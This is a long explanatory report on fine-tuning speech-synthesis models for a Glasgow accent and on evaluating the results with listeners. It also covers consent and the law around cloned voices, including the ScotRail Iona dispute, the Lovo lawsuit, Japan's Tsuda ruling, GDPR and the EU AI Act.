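Most recent models have several parts, and not all of them are worth training. In CosyVoice 3, a language model predicts audio codes, a second network turns the codes into a spectrogram, and a vocoder turns the spectrogram into sound. The Singapore researchers tuned one part at a time. Training the language model changed the accent most, training the second network made no audible difference, and training the vocoder always added noise like static. This is weak evidence, because one of the researchers judged the results by ear and they used only five validation examples. But it fits XTTS, where pronunciation depends mostly on the part that predicts the codes. The volunteer should start with the language model and not train the vocoder.

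| Experiment | Part trained | Speech | Learning rate | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Singlish, Can or Not?* | Chatterbox's code-predicting transformer | About 34 hours | 0.00001 | 100 passes (73,600 steps) |
| *Singlish, Can or Not?* | CosyVoice 3's language model and spectrogram network | About 34 hours | 0.0000005 | 200 passes |
| Yeo and colleagues | CosyVoice2's language model | 10 to 100 hours | 0.0001 | 200 passes |
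| Chen and colleagues | Rank-16 LoRA and other small adapters on a model built from F5-TTS | About 3 hours for Nanjing | 0.00001 | 100,000 steps |

The learning rates for the two CosyVoice models differ by a factor of 200, so copying a number from another project is of little use. The default in the chosen model's LoRA script is a better starting point. If the loss jumps around or the speech turns to noise, the volunteer can divide the rate by three or ten and start again.

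These experiments also ran much longer than a home project needs to. Chatterbox's training loss fell from 6.0 to about 0.001, which means it had practically memorised the training clips. Its accent still carried over to new speakers, but a shorter run might have worked just as well. The hobbyist with half an hour of speech made only six passes through the recordings.

A reasonable first run on 5.5 hours of speech trains a rank-16 adapter for five passes over the data. At eight clips per step, the 3,300 clips take about 410 steps per pass, or about 2,000 steps in all. The volunteer should save a copy of the adapter every 250 steps and compare the copies later.

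Unsloth estimates that a few passes through three hours of speech take one to two hours on an Nvidia T4, an older data-centre card. If "a few" means three, five passes through 5.5 hours of speech would take about three times as long, or three to six hours, on the same card with a model of similar size. A newer 24 GB card should be faster. The hobbyist rented an H100, a far more powerful card, but by the 16-byte estimate, even full fine-tuning of the smaller Qwen3-TTS would fit on the volunteer's computer.

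### Asking people from Glasgow

Working alone, the volunteer can discard the worst copies of the adapter, and software may help a little. Of the automatic measures that Zhong and colleagues tested, Voxlect, a program for identifying accents, did best on whole sentences. The distance between its embeddings of the real and synthetic sentence correlated at 0.46 with the number of parts listeners marked as wrong, but at only 0.27 with their accent ratings. This measure may be accurate enough to narrow eight copies to three, but it is not accurate enough to choose the final one.

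The last comparison needs listeners who know the accent. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, only one of the 25 listeners was Scottish. Listeners from Aberdeen or Edinburgh may not be ideal either, because they could accept a general Scottish accent that Glaswegians would not take for a local one.

The volunteer can copy the test by Zhong and colleagues, in which listeners rate voice and accent separately and mark words. They recruited 15 local listeners for each voice, and each person judged 50 pairs of real and synthetic recordings in about 40 minutes. They asked listeners to make three to seven marks in most sentences. The volunteer could choose 12 sentences and pair the narrator's real recording of each with four other versions: the untrained model, the adapter trained on the narrator, the adapter trained on all ten speakers, and a second real recording by the narrator. That makes 48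 pairs. The scores for the second real recording show how high these listeners are willing to score.

The questions need careful wording. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) collected 15,360 ratings from 320 native speakers of English or Japanese, using four sets of instructions. It concluded that both the instructions and the choice of raters matter, and that simply asking about "naturalness" has limitations. A listener could reasonably call a clear American voice natural even when the target is a Glasgow accent, so it is better to ask "How closely does this match the way people in Glasgow speak?" and to ask separately whether the speech is easy to follow.

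Some answers will not be usable. Zhong and colleagues excluded people who marked fewer than two or more than eight parts per sentence on average, and people who gave voice and accent the same score in more than 80% of pairs, which left 47 of 60 listeners. Those 47 still agreed only modestly about which parts were wrong, scoring 0.18 to 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A mark from one listener may therefore mean nothing, but a syllable that ten listeners marked is worth investigating.

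Small differences in the ratings may also be due to chance. Suppose 15 listeners rate both models, and the gain for each listener is the adapter's average rating minus the untrained model's. If these gains have a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin of error for the average gain is about 0.28 points either way. An average gain of 0.1 would then be no reason to prefer the adapter, but a gain of 0.8 would be convincing.

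The two speakers kept out of training need a separate, shorter test. If the accent is strong in the narrator's voice but weak in theirs, the adapter has mostly learned the voices in the training set rather than the accent. This would matter only if the society later wanted a second voice, because the guide has one narrator.

The table lists common failures, the most likely cause of each, and a first remedy. Several causes can produce the same failure, so the volunteer should change one thing at a time and generate the same sentences again after each change.

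| What listeners notice | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Right voice, but still an American or general British accent | Adapter too weak, or attached to a part that has little effect on pronunciation | More steps or a higher adapter strength, on the part that predicts the codes |
| Accent fades with a new speaker's clip | Too few training speakers | More people rather than more hours from the narrator |
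| Static or hiss | A retrained vocoder, or noise in the recordings | Restore the original vocoder, then check the quietest parts of the clips |
| Speech is too fast | A fault in the training code, which the author of *TTS doesn't suck anymore* found with Qwen3-TTS | Update or correct the code before changing the recordings |
| Skipped, repeated or slurred words | Wrong transcripts, or an adapter at too high a strength | Check the transcripts, then lower the strength |
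| Single words and dates break down | No short clips in the training set | Record words and numbers separately |
| "Cannot" becomes "cannae" | Transcripts that follow the script instead of the speaker | Correct those transcripts and train again |

Lowering an adapter's strength can greatly reduce word errors. At a strength of 0.7, the accent adapters for ZONOS3-Mini all had word error rates near 6%, less than half their average at full strength. Those adapters imitated second-language accents and were built on an earlier version of the model, which its developers had not yet trained to avoid skipped and runaway speech. A Glasgow adapter may therefore behave differently, but trying a few strengths takes only minutes and requires no further training.

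## Recordings used beyond their purpose: Common Voice, ScotRail and Lovo

The twelve speakers in the Glasgow project know that the history society wants to use their recordings to make a synthetic narrator. Many other people whose speech ends up in a text-to-speech model agreed to a more vaguely described use, or believe they agreed to a different one.

### What Common Voice contributors gave away

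Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, runs Common Voice and releases the recordings under CC0, a standard copyright waiver written by the non-profit Creative Commons. People who accept CC0 give up their copyright as far as the law allows. The waiver is irrevocable and covers commercial use. Li Xinyuan and colleagues therefore needed no copyright permission to train XTTS-v2 on the recordings.

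CC0 also waives publicity and privacy rights in a person's "image or likeness", but it does not mention voices. A court would have to decide whether volunteers who read sentences aloud for a website also agreed to let strangers imitate their voices.

Anyone who downloads Common Voice must promise not to try to identify the speakers. Since October 2025, Mozilla has offered the collection only through its Mozilla Data Collective platform, which requires an account. The promise only partly protects contributors. A developer can train on a voice without knowing whose it is, and people who later download the model have not made the promise. If the model reproduces a contributor's timbre, a friend may recognise it.

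This is less likely when dozens of people recorded an accent, as with Scottish in the Johns Hopkins experiment, than when one person supplied all the speech, as with German after filtering. Converting the recordings to other voices makes contributors harder to recognise, but the converted speech has the timbre of an audiobook reader, whose consent also matters.

Under copyright, CC0 allows speech donated for recognition research to be used for synthesis, but that use may be unfair to the people who donated it. Mozilla's researchers wrote in 2020 that they had designed the collection for speech recognition, but that it could be useful for other purposes, such as language identification. Someone who recorded a few sentences so that phones would understand Scottish people might be glad to hear a screen reader with a Scottish accent but object strongly to a model that speaks in their own voice.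 Explaining synthesis to new contributors would resolve this for future recordings, but not for those already released.

### The licences of VCTK and L2-ARCTIC

The speakers in two smaller collections had more reason to expect that their recordings would be used for speech synthesis. VCTK, from the University of Edinburgh, takes its name from the university's Voice Cloning Toolkit. Texas A&M University and Iowa State University made L2-ARCTIC, a collection of English read by non-native speakers, partly for research on changing a speaker's voice or accent.

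| Collection | Speakers | Licence | Commercial use | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | Many thousands of volunteers | CC0 | Yes | Mainly speech recognition |
| VCTK | 110 English speakers with various accents | CC BY 4.0 | Yes, with credit | Speech synthesis and voice cloning |
| L2-ARCTIC | 24 people with six first languages | CC BY-NC 4.0 | No | Voice and accent conversion, detecting mispronunciation |

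L2-ARCTIC would be a risky choice if the history society wanted a Hindi-accented narrator for guides it sells. The licence allows copying only for non-commercial purposes, and the volunteer has to copy the recordings to train a model on them. It is unsettled whether the trained model itself counts as an adaptation of the recordings.

Universities grant the licences for VCTK and L2-ARCTIC. The Creative Commons texts they use do not license publicity or privacy rights, and a university can waive only the rights it holds. "CC BY" on a download page therefore means people may copy the audio. Whether the speakers agreed to have their voices imitated depends on the forms they signed, which people downloading the files usually don't see.

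### ScotRail's announcer "Iona"

In 2025, the train operator ScotRail began using a synthetic Scottish announcer called Iona, made by the Swedish company ReadSpeaker. In BBC News' *'Stop using my voice'*, the voice artist Gayanne Potter says she is "absolutely certain" that the voice is hers. She did a job for ReadSpeaker in 2021 that she understood was for accessibility and e-learning software. Two years later, a friend sent her a link to Iona on the company's website. She had been in dispute with ReadSpeaker for two years when she learned that the voice was on trains.

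ReadSpeaker and Gayanne Potter disagree about what the contract allowed. According to Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice*, ReadSpeaker pointed to a "very clear contract" that let it use synthesised voices "for businesses and organisations". Potter says she did not know the contract allowed the company to sell her voice as part of an AI product. Classic FM also reports that Sky News saw correspondence in which ReadSpeaker appeared to assure her agents that it would never sell the recordings to anyone else.

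Both could be true, because a company can sell a synthetic voice and keep the recordings it came from. That distinction would not help Potter much, since customers can have Iona read out any text they type. A promise about recordings also needs to cover the models trained on them and the speech those models produce.

Potter also describes harm that a fee for the original job would not cover. She has to compete for work with what she calls a robotic version of herself, and she read posts mocking the voice by people who did not realise it came from a real person. She asked the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, for help, but it said the case was outside its jurisdiction because ReadSpeaker controlled the data.

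ScotRail at first said it had no plans to remove Iona and that the dispute was between Potter and ReadSpeaker. In June, Scotland's First Minister, John Swinney, said ScotRail was "fixing" the system (Villegas, 2025, *Scotrail 'fixing' controversial use of AI voiceover, Swinney says*). By late August, the operator had decided to replace the voice (Villegas, 2025, *Scotrail to replace controversial AI announcer*).

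Iona's replacement arrived in December 2025 and uses the voice of Vannessa Sloan, a ScotRail employee (Claridge, 2025, *ScotRail launches new AI announcer*). ScotRail chose her after eight staff members recorded samples, and she then recorded words, sentences and station names over 18 studio sessions (Russell, *ScotRail has new AI announcer after 'stolen voice' row*). A statement in Rail Technology Magazine calls the new system "ethically produced" and names ReadSpeaker as the partner again. The new voice started on one class of train, and ScotRail planned to replace Iona on the rest during 2026.

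Sloan evidently knew what the recordings were for, which is a clear improvement. But Russell does not say whether ReadSpeaker may sell Sloan's voice to other customers, or what happens to the announcements if Sloan leaves ScotRail. Russell also found Iona still for sale on ReadSpeaker's website, so ScotRail's decision removed one customer but did not resolve Potter's complaint against ReadSpeaker.

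### How Lovo got its actors' recordings

There is a much fuller record of a New York lawsuit that two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, filed in May 2024 against Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voice-overs by subscription. In July 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken ruled on Lovo's request to dismiss the case. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' account is true and decides only whether it would give them a legal claim, so the facts in *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025) are still allegations.

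Both actors sold their recordings through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work. In October 2019, a user called "tomlsg", whom the actors identify as Lovo's co-founder Tom Lee, asked Sage to read what he described as test scripts for radio advertisements. When she asked how the recordings would be used, he replied that they would be heard only internally and would "not require rights of any sort". Lovo paid her $400. In May 2020, an anonymous user who turned out to be a Lovo employee hired Lehrman for $1,200 and assured him that the recordings were for internal, academic research. Before delivering the files, Lehrman asked for and received a guarantee that the scripts would not be used for anything else.

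In 2023 the actors heard a podcast with a synthetic narrator that sounded just like Lehrman. They found that Lovo was offering subscribers his voice as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". Lovo told their lawyers that it had made both characters from the Fiverr recordings, with full permission. It also said that sales were negligible and that it had removed the voices anyway, which the actors dispute.

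### The 2025 ruling, claim by claim

| Claim | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continues | The Fiverr messages plausibly limited what Lovo could do |
| New York Civil Rights Law, on commercial use of a voice without written consent | Continues | "Voice" includes a recognisable digital copy |
| New York consumer protection law | Continues | Lovo promised subscribers commercial rights that it allegedly did not have |
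| Copyright: Sage's own recording in promotional material | Continues | Lovo had not bought the right to promote its product with it |
| Copyright: training | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The complaint did not explain what training involved |
| Copyright: the clones' speech | Dismissed | Imitating the sound of a recording does not copy it |
| Copyright: helping subscribers to infringe | Dismissed | The actors did not show that subscribers had copied the original recordings |
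| Federal trademark law: false association | Dismissed | The voices were the product, not a sign of who made it |
| Federal trademark law: false advertising | Dismissed | Lovo presented the voices as clones, and this law does not cover false claims about licensing |
| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and showed no out-of-pocket loss |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion (taking property) and unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law takes the place of such claims |

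Copyright protected the actors' recordings but not their voices. US law lets anyone make a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one, and Oetken applied this to software as well as to human impersonators. Sage could therefore pursue a copyright claim against Lovo for using a short clip of her recording in an investor presentation, but not for sentences generated in the "Sally Coleman" voice.

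Fiverr's standard terms let the buyer of a voice-over use it forever and for any purpose except commercials, which cost extra. Lovo argued that these terms allowed training. Oetken found it plausible that the parties had replaced them with narrower ones in their Fiverr messages, because both actors had asked what the recordings were for before handing them over. Without those questions, Lovo would have had a much better argument that it could train on the recordings. Oetken also rejected, for now, Lovo's objection that a contract could not be made under anonymous usernames.

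The Civil Rights Law normally gives people one year to sue after the first publication. Oetken let the claim continue partly because a clone keeps producing new speech, which may restart that one-year period. He also warned that Lovo's subscribers could be liable under this law. Anyone who downloads a voice model made by someone else faces a similar risk, since a developer's assurance about rights does not replace the speaker's consent.

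The actors then rewrote their claim about training, and Lovo asked the court to dismiss the new version too in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The actors responded in *Lehrman et al v. Lovo Inc* (2025) that converting recordings into another format does not remove their protection. Lovo called the claim "conclusory, speculative, and factually unmoored" in its *Reply Memorandum of Law in support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a list of pending and settled lawsuits dated 31 August 2026, still included the case and showed no settlement.

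The actors may have trouble collecting any money they win. The case page on the legal news site Law360, *Lehrman et al v. Lovo, Inc* (2024), links to a June 2026 bankruptcy round-up in which a company selling AI voice software entered Chapter 7, the US liquidation procedure in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. The summary does not name the company, but it is probably Lovo, given where the link appears. A voice company's assets could include its models and recordings.

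### What a consent form needs to settle

Lehrman and Sage asked sensible questions and got written answers, yet the words "research" and "internal" still left room for a dispute. Naming the product is safer, because "audio guides published by the society" is much harder to interpret broadly than "research purposes".

A speaker also needs to know which languages and accents the model will produce. Recordings in Spanish can make a model speak English with a Spanish accent. A narrator may be happy for their synthetic voice to speak English with a Glasgow accent, but not to speak French or exaggerate the accent until it sounds like a joke. The other speakers may be willing to let the model reproduce their accent but not their timbre.

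Who may use the model matters as much as the purpose. A society that keeps its adapter on one computer can check every script. If it publishes the weights, strangers can make the narrator's voice endorse a product or insult a neighbour. The consent form therefore needs a separate question about publication, so that a speaker can agree to the audio guide but refuse to have the weights published.

Payment for voice work usually depends on how the client will use the recording, and may include royalties. Lehrman's $1,200 and Sage's $400 were for single jobs, but a client can use a clone for any number of jobs. A fair fee for a clone might be a share of the income or a payment for each year of use. Volunteers may not want money, but they should know whether the society intends to sell the guides.

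The Lovo messages set no end date. In the Glasgow case, a fixed term would give the narrator a chance to reconsider when the technology or their own circumstances have changed. The form could use wording like this:

| Part | Wording for the Glasgow narrator |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Audio guides to Glasgow's history, with no advertising or political material |
| Languages and accents | English in my own accent, not exaggerated |
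| Users | Two named members of the society, who show me each script |
| Publication of weights | No, unless I sign a separate agreement |
| Payment | None for free guides, and an agreed share of any sales |
| Duration | Three years, and then only if I agree again |
| Withdrawal | The society deletes my recordings and every model trained on them within 30 days, and makes no new guides with my voice |

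The wording is an example, and a project that pays its speakers or sells its model should ask a lawyer. The wording also has to be true. The society can easily keep a promise to delete every model while it has the only copies.

### Withdrawal after the weights are public

Every clip slightly changes many of the adapter's parameters, and later changes build on earlier ones, so a trained model has no separate entry for each speaker that someone could delete. If one of the ten speakers withdraws, the reliable remedy is to delete the adapter and train a new one on the other nine. If the adapter was trained only on the narrator, the volunteer can just delete the file.

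After publication, the society can take down its own copy and upload a new version, but it cannot change or delete the copies other people have downloaded. Some users will have merged the adapter into the original model, or trained it further and published the result under another name. Most would never hear of the withdrawal, and those who did could ignore it. Researchers are working on "unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining the model from scratch, but even a perfect method would fix only the copies whose owners chose to apply it.

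A company that runs its model as an online service has more control, because it can switch a voice off for all its customers at once. Lovo says it did this for Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. But customers still have any audio they have already made. The history society would have the same problem with its finished guides, and someone could use a few seconds of a guide as a reference clip for zero-shot cloning. So even a project that never publishes its weights cannot offer complete withdrawal.

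To be accurate, the consent form would therefore need to state that speakers can withdraw completely only until the date of publication, and that afterwards the society can only stop its own use. Requiring people to register before they download the adapter would let the society write to them when a speaker withdraws, although it could not force them to delete anything.

### The case for broad licences

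Strict consent has a drawback, mainly for people whose accents existing models handle badly. The Johns Hopkins model and the British accent vector both depended on openly licensed recordings. If every new use required new permission, the Johns Hopkins researchers would have had to contact thousands of contributors, many of whom left no name.

Universities and volunteers often can't pay for private recordings as large companies can, and an accent with few paying customers may depend on their work. Narrow terms also become outdated. A 2017 consent form that listed every permitted use would probably have left out later techniques that the speaker would have welcomed.

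This is a strong argument for sharing recordings widely, but a weaker one for telling speakers little. VCTK has voice cloning in its name, and its licence still allows nearly as much as CC0. The argument is also much stronger for a model that learns an accent from dozens of people than for one that reproduces a single voice. With many speakers, each person gives up little and everyone with the accent may benefit, whereas Potter, Lehrman and Sage each needed their recognisable voice to earn a living.

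The Glasgow society could therefore ask all twelve speakers to release their recordings for training accent models, including models built by other people, and separately ask the narrator for permission to clone their voice. Some speakers will probably refuse the broad release because anyone could also use the files to clone their voices. The society would then have fewer hours of Glasgow speech to share.

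## Voices copied from public audio: the Tokyo ruling and new laws

Potter, Lehrman and Sage had sold recordings of their voices, so they could argue about what the buyers had agreed to. If a stranger clones someone's voice from a podcast, television or social media, the speaker has no contract to rely on and needs a legal right in the voice itself.

### Kenjiro Tsuda and the "Nanami" account

Kenjiro Tsuda is a Japanese voice actor known for his deep voice, whose best-known characters include Kento Nanami in the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. Between July 2024 and September 2025, someone posted at least 188 TikTok videos with a narrator who sounded like Tsuda, according to Jiji Press' *Lawsuit Filed in Japan against AI-Generated Voice Use* (2026). The account, called "Nanami", featured stories about urban legends and the paranormal and had more than 200,000 subscribers, according to ABC News'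 *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (2026). Viewers often remarked on the resemblance. Park (2026), in *日 '주술회전' 성우, 틱톡 상대로 "목소리도 지적재산권" 첫 판결 받았다*, puts the account's income at 500,000 to 750,000 yen a month, or very roughly $3,000 to $5,000.

Tsuda did not know who ran the account. In November 2025 he sued TikTok's operator in the Tokyo District Court to have the videos deleted. *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed* (Amber V, 2026) reports that his lawyers relied on publicity rights and Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act. TikTok answered that the narrator had a "generic male voice", and that the uploader had said on another website that the AI was trained on a friend. It also argued that the account and its data were gone, so there was nothing left to delete.

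On 30 September 2026 the court accepted the last argument and dismissed Tsuda's claim. But Presiding Judge Aya Takahashi said the human voice is "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait". She said that using Tsuda's voice without permission, with an obvious intention to exploit its commercial appeal, infringed his publicity rights. According to ABC News, no Japanese court had recognised a right to one's voice before.

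### Why Tsuda won the argument and lost the case

Japan has no statute on publicity rights. The courts developed them, and the leading case is a 2012 Supreme Court judgment about magazine photographs of the pop duo Pink Lady. The court held that famous people have an exclusive right to exploit the power of their name or face to attract customers. Other people infringe that right when they use the name or face solely to exploit that power. The court gave three examples: selling the likeness itself (as on a poster), putting it on goods to make them stand out, and using it in advertising.

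In August 2026, less than two months before the Tokyo ruling, an expert panel applied these categories to voices. Japan's Ministry of Justice published the panel's conclusions as guidelines on existing law in *肖像、声等の無断利用による民事責任の在り方に関する検討会 取りまとめ報告書* (2026). The first category can include narration, audiobooks and AI cover songs. To decide whether a clip uses a particular person's voice, the panel would consider how similar it sounds together with other clues, such as the title and description. The account name "Nanami" looks like such a clue, and makes the story about a friend's voice less convincing.

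A court can order deletion only if an infringement is continuing or likely to happen in future. Tsuda could show neither because the account was closed. A claim for damages would not have failed for that reason, because deleting a video does not undo what it earned, but Tsuda had sued the platform for deletion instead of suing the uploader for damages.

The ruling is a weaker precedent than it looks. A district court's decision does not bind other Japanese courts, and Takahashi could have dismissed the claim without deciding whether Tsuda had a right in his voice. Because TikTok won, it normally could not appeal against her reasoning. Tsuda had two weeks from receiving the judgment to appeal, and news coverage mentions no appeal. A higher court may not consider the voice question until another performer sues.

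There would be many possible cases. Park cites a survey in which a Japanese non-profit counted more than 40,000 social media posts using voices without permission, with 335 million views in total. The non-profit put the losses at 3 to 4.5 billion yen. That is 9 to 13 yen per view, which seems too high for lost advertising income alone. The estimate may include licence fees that the uploaders would probably never have paid.

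### People without a famous voice

Publicity rights protect commercial value, and most people's voices have none. Under the ministry's guidelines, a voice qualifies if it attracts customers in just one field or region, so a local radio presenter's voice might be protected.

Everyone also has a separate right not to have their voice used without good reason. This right protects dignity and peace of mind. A court decides whether the use goes beyond what people should have to tolerate by weighing the person's position, the purpose and manner of the use, and the need for it. Compensation is normally limited to mental distress. One of the panel's examples is a clone that reads out obscene text. An ordinary person would have about as strong a claim as a voice actor, and it would make no difference whether the uploader earned anything.

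Milder uses are harder to judge. The panel discussed a case in which someone clones a singer's voice out of curiosity and posts the result without making money. It found that the clone could harm the singer's interests in keeping their voice out of other people's control and in not having a false picture of themselves in circulation, but concluded only that such a post might infringe the singer's rights. Nippairen's *法務省検討会の「肖像・声の無断利用」報告書案 声優・実演家のためのやさしい解説ドキュメント* (2026), a guide by the Japanese actors' union to the panel's July draft, also warns members that a use without permission is not automatically unlawful.

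The Tokyo ruling does not help the neighbour much, because it concerned the commercial use of a famous voice. It also leaves open how similar a clone must be when no name or title points to the speaker, as is usual for someone unknown.

### Laws that could apply to a home project

Outside Japan, several laws and proposals deal with cloned voices. Some protect the speaker and others only require a label.

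| Law or proposal | Status | Whose voice | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU and UK versions | In force | Any identifiable living person | Collecting, storing, training on and publishing personal data |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | In force since August 2026 | Nobody's in particular | Marking synthetic audio and disclosing deepfakes |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Any individual | Publishing a voice without permission, and tools made for that purpose |
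| US NO FAKES bill | Introduced again in April 2025 | Any individual | Realistic digital replicas, and tools made to produce them |
| Danish amendment to the Copyright Act | Government draft of July 2025, with a planned start in March 2026 | Any individual | Publishing realistic digital imitations |
| UK right in one's voice | Campaign by the actors' union Equity and others | – | – |

The two proposals could change before they take effect. The NO FAKES bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Anyone publishing in Denmark should check whether parliament has adopted the amendment, and in what form.

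UK performers can control recordings of their performances, but not imitations of them. Famous people can sometimes sue for "passing off" if a business falsely suggests they have endorsed it. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won such a case in 2002 over a doctored photograph. An unknown narrator has no reputation to exploit in this way, which is one reason for Equity's campaign.

### Collecting public recordings

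Suppose the Glasgow volunteer runs short of recorded speech and considers downloading 20 hours of a local presenter's podcast. The first obstacle is copyright. UK law lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission only for non-commercial research, and making an audio guide is unlikely to count as research. The EU has a broader exception for text and data mining that includes commercial projects, unless the rights holder has opted out.

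The GDPR applies too, even though the presenter made the podcast public. The volunteer needs a legal basis for using the recordings, and consent is the clearest. Without it, the volunteer would have to show a "legitimate interest" that the presenter's interests do not override, which would be difficult when cloning the voice of someone who earns a living by speaking. The volunteer would also have to inform the presenter, normally within a month, and the presenter could object or ask the volunteer to delete the recordings.

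Article 2 of the GDPR exempts "purely personal or household activity". A daughter who clones her father's voice from family videos and plays it only to relatives is probably exempt. The volunteer is not, because the guide is for the society and its visitors.

### Training in private

Private training is the stage with the fewest legal limits. The household exemption still covers the daughter while she trains the model, though it does not excuse copyright infringement. Tennessee's law mainly restricts making a voice or a tool available to others, and the Danish draft covers only publication.

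The Japanese panel disagreed about whether training a model to produce a particular actor's voice could infringe publicity rights. Some members thought it could, because the whole process aims to exploit that voice. Others did not think training came close enough to the Supreme Court's three categories. The panel did agree that a court could step in early if a developer trained a model for this purpose and an order was necessary to prevent a later infringement. In practice, the actor would first have to find out about the training, which is unlikely when it happens on a home computer.

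### Publishing the weights

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that the household exemption does not cover putting personal data on the open internet. The case concerned Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a home page. She had no commercial purpose, but an unlimited number of people could read the page.

It is less obvious that model weights contain personal data, because they are a list of numbers. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, gave a model fine-tuned to mimic one person's voice as an example of one that cannot count as anonymous. An adapter trained on the presenter would therefore need a legal basis under the GDPR, just as the recordings do. Under the board's test, an adapter trained on many speakers is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting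 a speaker's data, or obtaining it by using the model, is insignificant. The German accent in the Johns Hopkins experiment would be a worrying case, because it came from a single speaker after filtering.

Tennessee's law also applies to people who distribute software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. The NO FAKES bill has a similar rule. An adapter trained only on the presenter fits these descriptions well, but a general model such as XTTS-v2 does not, because it has many uses besides imitating the presenter from a short clip.

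In the view of a panel at Japan's Ministry of Justice, a model is not itself a voice, but a business that charges for a model and advertises how easily it clones celebrities' voices would infringe their publicity rights. The business could also be jointly liable for what its users publish. Selling a dataset of one actor's voice could also infringe those rights, while selling a large mixed dataset generally would not. It is less clear how this applies to a hobbyist who gives away an adapter for free.

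Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio to ensure that software can recognise the output as synthetic. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), this duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems new to the market from that day, and providers of older systems have until 2 December 2026 to comply. COBALT, a law firm, notes that the European Commission has published guidelines on Article 50 and that there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

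An open-source licence does not remove the duty, because the Act's open-source exemption excludes systems covered by Article 50. A hobbyist who shares an adapter for free may still fall outside the duty, because the Act defines placing a system on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. An adapter file without a program to run it may also not be a complete "system". A company that builds the adapter into a product would find either argument much harder to make.

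### Publishing the audio

Article 50 also requires people who publish a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as realistic content that resembles an existing person, place or event and would falsely appear authentic. The duty does not apply to personal, non-professional use, and it is lighter for obviously artistic or satirical work. According to the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL, breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and earlier content needs no new labels.

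The Glasgow society is outside the EU, so these rules would affect it only if, for example, people in the EU used its guides. Following them anyway would be sensible, since one sentence at the start of a guide is enough to tell visitors that the narrator is synthetic.

Labelling a cloned voice as synthetic does not replace the speaker's permission. If the society published a clone of the presenter with a clear warning, nobody would be deceived, but the presenter would still have a synthetic competitor. In Japan, a disclaimer can defeat unfair competition claims that depend on confusion, but publicity rights apply even when nobody is confused.

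Someone who earns nothing from the audio can still be liable. The Japanese panel thought someone who posts a clone to gain followers could infringe publicity rights if the post drew a large audience and caused the performer actual business losses. Under Tennessee's law, a person can be liable for making a voice available to the public knowing that its owner has not authorised this. The Danish draft would not require a commercial purpose, so it would help the neighbour in the wedding video more clearly than Japanese law does.

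### A hired soundalike

Someone who can't get a famous speaker's permission might hire a person who sounds similar. In the 1980s, the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler to sing in a Ford commercial, but her agent refused. The agency hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backing singers, and told her to sound as much like Midler's recording as possible. The agency had permission to use the song, and the commercial didn't name or show Midler.

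In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a US federal appeals court held that Midler could sue under California law. "A voice is as distinctive and personal as a face," the judges wrote. They limited the decision to deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

The same reasoning could apply to a fine-tuned model. Suppose a company hires a man who can imitate Tsuda, trains an adapter on his recordings, and uses it to narrate advertisements. The man can consent to the use of his own recordings, but he cannot consent on Tsuda's behalf. Tennessee law defines "voice" to include a simulation if the sound is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual". TikTok's defence that the AI had learned from a friend would therefore not be enough by itself, even if it were true.

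If the man naturally sounds like Tsuda, a strong right for Tsuda could prevent him from working as a narrator. The *Midler* decision partly avoids this problem because it requires deliberate imitation. Evidence of intent could include a company's instructions to the speaker, an earlier approach to the famous person or a suggestive product name. Without such evidence, the question is harder. In 2024 Scarlett Johansson said that a ChatGPT voice sounded "eerily similar" to hers, and according to ABC News, OpenAI announced it would stop using the voice. OpenAI maintained that it was another actress's natural speaking voice, and no court decided who was right.

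Accent makes these comparisons less reliable. Two narrators from Glasgow share many vowels and rhythms, and a listener who rarely hears Glaswegians may think they sound more alike than another Glaswegian would. Speaker-similarity scores do not fully solve this, since speaker embeddings can also reflect accent. A fair comparison would include other speakers from the same city, to show how much of the resemblance comes from the accent.

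### An accent from fifty speakers

The model in *Singlish, Can or Not?* learned Singapore English from 50 people. If its output had the accent but resembled none of them, nobody could bring a claim like Tsuda's, because listeners would not recognise any individual. The laws of Tennessee and Japan, the NO FAKES bill and the Danish draft all protect a person's voice, but none gives anyone rights over an accent.

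The 50 speakers still have rights in their recordings. They may have signed agreements that limit how the recordings are used, and the GDPR would apply to the collection and training if the project were in the EU or the UK. It could also apply to the weights if the model had memorised somebody's voice. The speaker in the reference clip has to agree as well, because the 50 speakers' permission to use their recordings for the accent doesn't cover cloning another person's voice.

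A voice that resembles no existing person is probably not a deepfake, so the duty to disclose deepfakes may not apply to it. But the duty to make synthetic audio recognisable to software applies whether or not the voice resembles someone, and it would cover the accent model if its provider is within the Act.

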